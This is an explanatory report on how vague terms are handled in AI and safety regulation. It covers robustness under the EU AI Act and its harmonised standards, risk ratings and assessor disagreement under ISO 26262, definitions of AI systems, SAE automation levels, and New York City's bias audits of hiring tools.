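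The first three rows describe the same X-rays. In the new country the system gives everybody lower scores, so fewer people reach the alarm threshold. The system becomes more dangerous because it misses 22 sick people instead of 8, but false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people fall from 990 to 495. Total errors therefore drop from 998 to 517, and the share of correct labels rises.

The first row shows AUROC, the probability that the system gives a random sick person a higher score than a random healthy one. It hardly changes, because a general fall in scores leaves their order much the same. Both medical studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare use AUROC before and after a change as their main measure of robustness. AUROC is a respectable research metric, but a clinic that uses a fixed alarm line would miss most of the problem if it relied on it.

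The drivers help the company choose between the rows. A patient missed by a screening programme can infect other people, so the company should look at the share of sick people caught. Because it is selling to a new country, it must also consider the change of population. Few patients have a reason to tamper with their own X-rays, so the last row is relevant only if the result affects something like a visa application.

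But the drivers do not show that 5 points is the right limit. Under the paper's approach, tolerance should be lower where the risk is higher, which is sensible but still leaves a range of possible limits. The paper's two questions remove ambiguity and much of the underspecification from "robust", but "appropriate" is still vague, and somebody has to choose a number to settle it.

#### How strong the evidence is

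The paper supports its argument by comparing the tuberculosis study with one on kidney cancer. Both used neural networks to find disease in medical images, but they tested robustness in different ways. The kidney researchers attacked their networks with six methods, each at three strengths, and measured how often the attacks succeeded and how much the AUROC changed. The tuberculosis researchers trained their network on X-rays from Shenzhen, China, and tested it, without any attacks, on other X-rays from Shenzhen and on a collection from the United States.

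This shows that competent researchers can mean different things by the word. It is weaker evidence that the two products need different tests, because each team may have studied what interested it. The kidney network also had to handle images from a different source than its training data, and a regulator might reasonably want both kinds of test for both products. No one asked several assessors to judge the same system under Article 15, so it is unknown how often the article's wording would change their verdicts.

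### General standards, sector standards and fixed numbers

Tamponi and colleagues want to keep general ("horizontal") standards for shared principles and terms, and add standards for particular fields. Each field would have a list of the changes its systems may face, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would run a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. The repository would also point providers to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out systems under an authority's supervision.

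A medical imaging standard could require testing the X-ray system on patients from each country where it is sold and reporting the share of sick patients it misses. A standard that also covered exam grading and power grids could not be so specific.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary, but says the general ones should be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and prefer the wording of the Commission's request, which allows specifications for particular sectors.

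In its standardisation request, the European Commission explains that not everything is fixed centrally because standards cannot always consider each specific intended purpose. For example, a limit of 5% missed patients would be meaningless for a system that allocates school places. The standards must instead offer at least "a range of technical solutions and options", which the provider assesses against its system's purpose. The Commission also values technology-neutral standards, partly because they let companies compete on equal terms.

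These are good reasons not to set a single number for all high-risk systems, but a standard can be precise in other ways. It could require every provider to name the performance measure, the changes tested and the largest acceptable drop in performance before testing begins, and to justify all three, much as Ziosi and colleagues recommend for frontier developers' risk criteria. The justifications would need their own criteria, and sector standards would help most in setting them.

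Time is the main obstacle. In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals that the Commission had not requested until the committee had dealt with public comments on the requested ones, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. The committee is late with its general standards, so it is unlikely to produce a dozen sector-specific ones soon. The proposed repository could be faster, but contributions from providers would be only informative, and providers would be suggesting tests that authorities might later use to judge them.

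### EN 18286 and the missing standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and its second, on 31 August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including small drafting groups of already active experts and permission to publish a draft without a formal vote if the public enquiry went well. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Fewer steps and shorter discussions can speed up a standard, but they leave less time to debate what "appropriate" should mean.

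The first result was EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements and gives guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system, and provides a framework for governance, product lifecycle control, documentation and consistency. It applies to every sector. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but rejected it because the two documents use "risk" in different senses and their management systems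 have different aims. The ISO certificate described earlier therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity.

The new standard, EN 18286, does not set how accurate or robust a product has to be. Providers get a presumption of conformity only for the parts of the law that a standard covers, so the maker of the X-ray system could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption under Article 15. Its auditor could confirm that it had a documented testing procedure, but that would not settle which row of the table to choose.

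The publicity is less precise about this. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published by the British standards body BSI on 23 July, describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That was nearly three months too early, since the reference did not yet exist, and it omits the limit to Article 17. A buyer could easily conclude that a company using EN 18286 sells products that comply with the whole Act. CEN-CENELEC does name Article 17 on its page, but also claims there that "This standard changes everything." The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, described it more carefully in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), welcoming the translation of legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

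EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to get a reference, so when it took effect, providers had no presumption of conformity to rely on for risk management, data, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A later Luxembourg government factsheet from Portail Qualité still lists the risk management standard (prEN 18228) and the first part of a "trustworthiness framework" (prEN 18229-1) as under development. Robustness is one of the framework's subjects. The factsheet lists 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in progress, but most of the published ones give no presumption of conformity.

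The Act originally gave providers two or three years before the high-risk rules applied, and the first deadline would have arrived in August 2026 with almost no standards in place. In late 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, then revised the Act's timetable. The extra time gives JTC 21 a chance to finish the standards but does not make them more precise. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need to extend that too.

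Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" as an alternative to harmonised standards. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Providers' own documents

Companies have to design and test their products while they wait for the harmonised standards. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article for Just Security, the law professor Ignacio Cofone (2026) argues that this work is increasingly replacing public rules. In Cofone's view, AI providers, more than regulators, now set the standards by which others judge their systems, and providers' own documents fill the gap that public bodies have left.

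Article 15 fits this description fairly well. Without a harmonised standard, the X-ray company has to decide what "appropriate" means, probably in a test plan or an internal policy. A competent authority that later examines the product will start from that document. The company may still have to make this decision after the accuracy standard arrives, because the Commission has asked for a standard under which providers select and declare their own metrics and levels.

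For now, the company's test plan has little legal force. Providers may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the Act using books, guides or legal opinions, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out that this gives no presumption of conformity. If an authority decides that the company should have counted missed patients, the company must defend its choice.

That could change if JTC 21 adopts a clause that tells providers to determine their own criteria. The company's plan would then follow a harmonised standard, and the burden of proof would move to the authority. In this respect, Cofone's concern applies more to a loose standard than to a delay in adopting one.

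European companies also have reasons to want the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. The freedom to interpret "appropriate" is less useful to a start-up without a legal department than to a large company that can pay lawyers to defend its interpretation. Some firms still dislike detailed rules, as Synthesia's complaint about rigid regimes showed.

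### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the drafting

If a committee decides what the law means in practice, outsiders may want to know who sits on it and how it reached its decisions. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see its minutes or its members' affiliations. The group wanted the Commission to publish both and to make consultants disclose their clients.

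In the letter that opened the inquiry, the European Ombudsman observed that the drafters make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones. The X-ray table contains several examples, such as whether a system may miss more sick people in return for fewer false alarms. That choice depends partly on whose interests count, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity that works by consensus, and that the Commission may not interfere with the technical content as long as the law's objectives are met. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. It argued that industry has a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards, and that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the people who build AI systems.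 The Commission also refused to treat minutes and drafts like finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect, and that disclosing preparatory documents could harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

CEN-CENELEC added that its internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in its work. It pointed to the public enquiry on each draft, a committee website and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers.

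On the question of dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure is less reassuring because it is unclear who the independents were. A consultant whose clients include AI companies might choose that category in good faith, and the complainants specifically wanted to know who such consultants' clients were. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot check their affiliations there.

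The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the drafting more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the decision two days later.

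More open drafting would help assessors as well as campaigners. Suppose the final standard on robustness requires "suitable" tests. If the minutes showed that the committee meant these to cover changes in population, an assessor could hold the X-ray company to that reading. While the minutes stay closed, the people who know what the drafters meant are those who attended the meetings, and some of them may work for the companies whose products the standard covers.

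## Risk ratings and "unreasonable risk" in automated driving standards

Carmakers have had much longer than AI developers to settle their safety vocabulary. Their main standard for electronic failures, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 and is based on an older, general standard for safety-related electronics. It has numbered scales and a lookup table, and many engineers are trained to use it, so it is a good test of how far definitions can get assessors to agree.

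ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that what counts as reasonable depends on "valid societal or moral concepts". In practice, the standard replaces that phrase with a rating procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment, so auditors don't have to check a braking system against societal or moral concepts, which they could hardly do.

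### How the ratings combine

Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often drivers encounter the situation, from E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (on almost every drive), with E0 for situations too improbable to consider. Controllability depends on how many drivers or other people at risk could usually avoid the harm: at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2 and fewer than 90% for C3. C0 is for events that people can generally control.

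A table then converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Level A is the least demanding and D the most. Below A comes QM, for "quality management", where a company's ordinary quality controls are enough. The table amounts to a simple sum, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. If none of the ratings is zero, then

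$$S + E + C = 10 \Rightarrow \text{D}, \quad 9 \Rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 8 \Rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 7 \Rightarrow \text{A}$$

and anything lower gives QM. A zero on any scale also gives QM.

Two assessors who agree on the ratings will always reach the same level, so this step is fully verifiable, but the ratings themselves are less so. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure, for instance, can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. A commuter who drives over a railway crossing every morning encounters it on almost every drive but spends only a few seconds a day on it.

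The procedure also doesn't require anyone to specify how much risk is reasonable, for example as an acceptable number of deaths per billion kilometres. Engineers derive a level, do the work it requires, and treat the remaining risk as reasonable.

### A worked hazard

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 risk assessments from car industry projects, all of cars that produce drive force when they should not. In one, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The car then pushes forward by itself. The collision could kill, so the severity is S3, and drivers meet junctions on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends on how many drivers would brake or steer away in time. At a steady 40 km/h, the car would reach the person in about three seconds.

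The table below shows the three possible answers, with some of the software tests from the 2011 edition, as reproduced in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Drivers who could usually avoid harm | Rating | Level | Fault injection and resource usage tests | Comparison of design model and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
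| Under 90% | C3 | D | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| 90% to just under 99% | C2 | C | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| 99% or more | C1 | B | Recommended | Recommended |

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to see whether the software copes. An engineer who changes a rating from C3 to C2 weakens the case for doing it, even though the car, the junction and the pedestrian are the same. Khastgir and colleagues say that comparing the model with the code adds considerable cost, and that the industry always tends towards lower levels to save money. In *From risks to requirements*, a study of factory and mobile machinery by Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), survey respondents estimated that raising a control system from the lowest safety integrity level to the next would add about 80% to costs or resources on average, though individual answers varied widely.

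The engineers in the junction case chose C1, which gives level B, while an AI model tested by Wu and colleagues rated the case C3, which gives level D. The researchers count the model's answer as an error because the distance and the car's deceleration left "a realistic opportunity for avoidance". That is a good reason to reject C3, but it does not show that 99% of drivers would avoid the person rather than, say, 95%, which would make the rating C2 and the level C.

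In principle, an experiment could settle which controllability class applies. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* describes an industry code of practice under which a driver assistance system qualifies for C2 if 20 ordinary drivers try it and none of them fails. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, 20 out of 20 would still succeed about 4% of the time (0.85 to the power of 20). A perfect score is therefore decent evidence that at least 85% of drivers could cope, which is the level the code aims at, but it is not enough to show the 90% in the definition of C2. To demonstrate 90% with 95% confidence, a company would need to test 29 drivers without a failure, and to demonstrate the 99% for C1 it would need 299. Few companies will do this for every combination of road, speed and weather, and the code also allows them to ask experts.

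### How far assessors disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested the judgements of 12 engineers, eight of them safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. Working in three groups of four, the engineers rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. The exercise ran for four 25-minute rounds, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third. Before the third round, they gave the engineers rules for deriving severity and controllability from measurable quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision.

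| Round | Rules | Pod drives into someone | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A, A |

The gap in the second round matters most in practice because one group would have left the risk of hitting a pedestrian to ordinary quality control, with no ISO 26262 requirements, while the other two wanted the standard's second-strictest level.

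This disagreement is evidence of a wording problem only if tighter wording reduces it, and the results on that were mixed. In the third round, the groups agreed less than the researchers expected. In the fourth, all the groups rated one hazard at level A, although one group still rated its severity differently from the other two. Controllability ratings became more spread out after the rules were introduced. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they assumed everyone would choose E4, but exposure ratings also varied a great deal.

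Their explanation is that they had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out the type of collision, for example, so the experts supplied their own assumptions. This is plausible, and two of the three groups thought the rules made the process more objective. The agreement in the fourth round could also have come from practice, since no comparison group did four rounds without rules. The experts were also applying a standard for passenger cars to a vehicle with no driver, steering wheel or pedals, which probably made controllability unusually hard to judge.

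The rules also had a validity problem, because they could give a worse rating when there was more time to react. For a pod that can brake at 0.4 g or more and is travelling at less than 11 km/h, over 6 metres from an obstacle, they give C0 if the collision is one to two seconds away, but the worse rating of C1 if it is more than two seconds away. If all three groups had followed this rule faithfully, they would have agreed on an answer that makes little sense. The researchers told participants not to question the rules' validity and left the issue for future work.

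Other studies also found that expertise does not guarantee consistency. Galaske and colleagues tested 19 BMW employees with experience of controllability assessments, and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance, in a driving simulator. In some scenarios the steering pulled to the right, and in others the car asked the driver to take over because of an obstacle. The experts' ratings varied about as much as the novices'. The spread differed significantly in only one of eight scenarios, and eight tests have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The experts tended to judge the situations as more serious, which is the safer direction. Participants rated the situations on a scale of disturbance, so the study does not show how often they would have chosen different C classes.

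Malm and colleagues asked analysts in the Nordic countries to rate machinery hazards under two related standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. In the most scattered case, 18 answers under ISO 13849-1 covered all six possible results, and only two matched the example the case came from. In another case, 12 of 19 answers matched. When the same analysts rated mobile machines under both standards, they reached equivalent levels only 51% of the time. Cases with easier descriptions produced more matches under ISO 13849-1, so some of the disagreement may come from how people describe a hazard rather than from the standard's terms. The analysts typically spent about 40 minutes on nine cases, much less than a company would.

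### Where assessors agree

Two other studies of ISO 26262 ratings are more encouraging. In *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016) gave eight master's students a step-by-step method and templates for assessing an electronic steering lock. The students had worked in the car industry for one to four years alongside their studies, and most had never done an ISO 26262 risk assessment. They filled in 84% of the rating fields correctly on their own and 87.5% in groups. Five students got every field right, but two got half or fewer. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer of the method's developers or if a senior engineer accepted it.

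Wu and colleagues had two engineers review each of their 3,000 cases after a calibration phase that covered definitions and difficult examples. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries. However, they were reviewing analyses from earlier workshops, which would tend to pull both towards the same answer. The 90% figure also includes written descriptions and is not corrected for chance agreement.

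The strangers in the pod workshop and the calibrated engineers used much the same definitions of S3 and C2, but the engineers also had shared examples and a common procedure. These may contribute more to consistency than the definitions do, though the studies differ too much for a strict comparison. A customer who reads "ASIL B" cannot tell which kind of group assigned the rating.

AI models do not yet reliably match engineers' risk ratings. When Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, three worked examples for each case, the best result matched the engineers' integrity level 53% of the time. On controllability, most of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did worse than a crude rule based only on whether a driver was present and how close the other road user was. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

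### The standard's remedy for doubt

According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), ISO 26262 compensates for the lack of a truly objective rating method by requiring engineers to classify hazards conservatively. In the junction case, engineers unsure whether to choose C1 or C2 should choose C2 and accept level C. This requirement partly answers the standard's critics because it counteracts the commercial pressure to assign lower levels. But it only helps when engineers recognise that they are unsure, so it would not affect a group that confidently rates a collision as QM.

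The German car industry association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results, but only for collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers record the evidence behind each controllability rating, including results from fault injection and studies with observers, so that a reviewer can trace it. Two groups might still disagree, but the record would let a third party see, for example, that one had assumed a head-on collision and the other a glancing one.

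### Standards for systems that learn

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when the camera, the processor and the code are all working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk, so the disagreements over severity and controllability are likely to carry over.

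UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It explicitly covers risk assessment and requires developers to identify and document hazards, which also helps them monitor risks after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It adds processes for designing and assuring AI components, including monitoring their performance throughout the vehicle's life. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole system and written safety requirements for it. They must then trace those requirements to the AI component, but Nolte and colleagues complain that the document gives no specific method for this.

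The lack of a link between a component's score and the vehicle's behaviour is a serious gap, because an assessor cannot tell from the score alone whether the risk is reasonable. Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of the pedestrians in a set of video frames. The missing 0.5% could be single frames scattered across many people, which the next frame corrects almost immediately, or every frame of one child in a dark coat. A detector with the second pattern of misses is far more dangerous, though its score is identical and just as precise.

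### Three definitions of an AI system

Nolte and colleagues argue that standards and researchers separate AI from other software too sharply. Much of the difficulty in assuring automated cars comes from unpredictable roads, which affect hand-written software as well. But ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to AI systems, so a manufacturer still has to decide which systems count as AI, and the answer depends on which definition it uses.

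An emergency brake might follow a single rule written by an engineer: brake fully if the radar data imply a collision within 1.5 seconds and the driver has not braked.

| Document | What makes something an AI system | The emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | An engineered system generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that humans define | Included |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It uses a model that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge" | Excluded |
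| EU AI Act | A machine-based system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Open to dispute |

A trained pedestrian detector counts as AI under the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/PAS 8800. Nolte and colleagues argue, in relation to the Act, that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be said to infer predictions or decisions, but the Act's recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. An emergency brake that only executes such rules is therefore probably outside the Act's definition, but a company could truthfully advertise it as "AI-powered" under ISO/IEC 22989 and as free of AI under ISO/PAS 8800. A buyer who saw either claim without the definition would learn very little about the brake.

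Nolte and colleagues prefer the ISO/PAS 8800 definition because it gives a clear distinguishing property. It is the most useful of the three for engineers, but its word "completely" has borderline cases. If the engineer writes the rule but lets a program choose the 1.5 seconds by analysing recorded drives, two careful assessors could disagree about whether the emergency brake contains an AI model, and therefore whether ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it.

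### Automation levels as safety grades

The best-known vocabulary for automated cars comes from SAE International, an engineering society. Its document J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to how much of the driving the system does. Critics often say that people read the levels as safety grades and assume a Level 4 car is safer than a Level 2 car.

A vehicle's automation level does not show how well it avoids crashes. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains in a note to its scope that vehicles at any level of driving automation may have crash-avoidance features. The pod in the workshop was a Level 5 vehicle, yet the experts rated its hazards anywhere from QM to C. Its level meant that no human would drive it, but did not indicate how well it would avoid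 pedestrians.

SAE has responded more to misunderstandings in general than to this one. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) quotes the introduction to the 2021 edition, which mentions corrections and clarifications for "frequently misunderstood concepts". In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a representative called J3016 "sort of the 'Constitution'" of driving-automation definitions and said that other documents add more detailed terms, including one from a committee on verification and validation.

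This is a fair defence of the document, since a vocabulary does not have to specify how safe a car should be. The defence is less help to car buyers, who are more likely to see "Level 3" in an advertisement than to read 41 pages of definitions. They see SAE's clarifications only if the carmaker repeats them.

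## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

Under ISO 26262, engineers use judgment to assign three ratings, which a fixed table combines. New York City's Local Law 144 gives auditors of hiring software an exact formula but largely leaves employers to judge whether their software needs an audit.

The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score résumés or rank applicants. An employer that uses one in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary on its website and notify applicants who live in the city. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

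### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 120 men for interview. The impact ratio for women is then

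$$\frac{40/100}{60/120} = \frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.80$$

A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is just high enough to avoid this, but it would be 0.78 if the tool had selected one fewer woman.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, so a bias audit can report impact ratios without the verdict that audits normally include. Employers have to publish the ratios, but the law requires no specific action in response to them, as Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) explains. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws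 against discrimination.

Even this formula left room for interpretation. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 54% contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor always divides by the highest rate. Auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the rules let them leave out very small groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, 42% of Black applicants and three of the four Native Hawaiian applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 if the auditor compares them with white applicants, but 0.56 if the comparison is with Native Hawaiian applicants.

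For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, often well away from the median. If 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. An employer that interviews only the top 20 might interview 15 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.33. The published ratio would be exact, but it wouldn't measure the tool's effect on who gets an interview.

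### Which tools the law covers

The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes the law as applying when employers use a tool's score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Substantially" is vague, so DCWP's rules narrow the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

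A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* asked about a score based 90% on interview ratings and 10% on machine learning. The table applies the final rules to that case and some invented ones.

| How the employer uses the tool's score | Covered? |
|---|---|
| As the only factor in choosing whom to interview | Yes |
| 34% of the total, with two other criteria at 33% each | Yes |
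| 50% of the total, with an interview worth 50% | No |
| 10% of the total, with interview ratings worth 90% | No |
| To reverse a decision that the interviewers have made | Yes |

The cut-off is fairly precise, if odd. A tool that determines half of the total can fall outside the law, while one that determines about a third needs an audit. Many employers will not have such percentages. A recruiter may glance at a score, read the résumé and form an impression, and the employer then has to decide how much the score mattered. Two employers using identical software can reach different answers, so the same applicant could be protected by an audit at one company but not at the other.

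DCWP therefore removed much of the vagueness from "substantially", but made whether the law applies depend on facts that usually only the employer knows. Assessors with full access to a company's hiring process might well agree on whether the law applied, but an applicant would have no way to check.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and it stayed. Companies that sell hiring tools also lobbied for narrower definitions, arguing that the law was too broad and burdensome.

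One argument for the narrower scope is that a biased score does less damage when it counts for only 10% of a decision. Wright and colleagues also accept that the wording may encourage employers to rely less on such tools, and they add that regulators commonly let companies work out whether a rule applies to them. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) advised employers to determine whether the law covered their tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a "highly fact-specific analysis".

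### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested how much of the required information applicants could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They obtained audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

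Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish one could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law applied to all 267, to 100%, if it applied only to those 14. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach because they don't know whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for missing documents, six of which could explain a missing audit.

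| Why nobody can find an audit | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It posted the audit somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

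The seventh explanation is that some notices may seem to be missing because employers can send them by post or email instead of publishing them. Some employers may also do more than the law requires. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, and the replies alone are not enough to show that any of them was wrong. Another company used such hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which would be an effect of the law even though it produced no audit.

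The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits to the pool they sampled from, which could have raised the count.

### Audits that stay private

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several complained that the law's scope was too open to interpretation, and one said clients first ask whether an audit is a good use of resources. Some interviewees sell audits and would gain from a wider law, but the employers' replies to Wright and colleagues are consistent with the interviewees' accounts.

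The interviews also raised doubts about the data. Vendors were often reluctant to release it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half female. One auditor pointed out that the guidance contained very little about sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor would not do this, but an applicant could not tell from the finished table whether the rows had been picked this way.

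Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements in the published reports. The low number could reflect fairly even treatment of groups or selective publication. Several auditors told the research team that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them, and some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement.

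Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because a full set of DCWP's tables contains 23 ratios, so many audits can have at least one low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Timko and Schmidt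 write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement could bring it business.)

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication.

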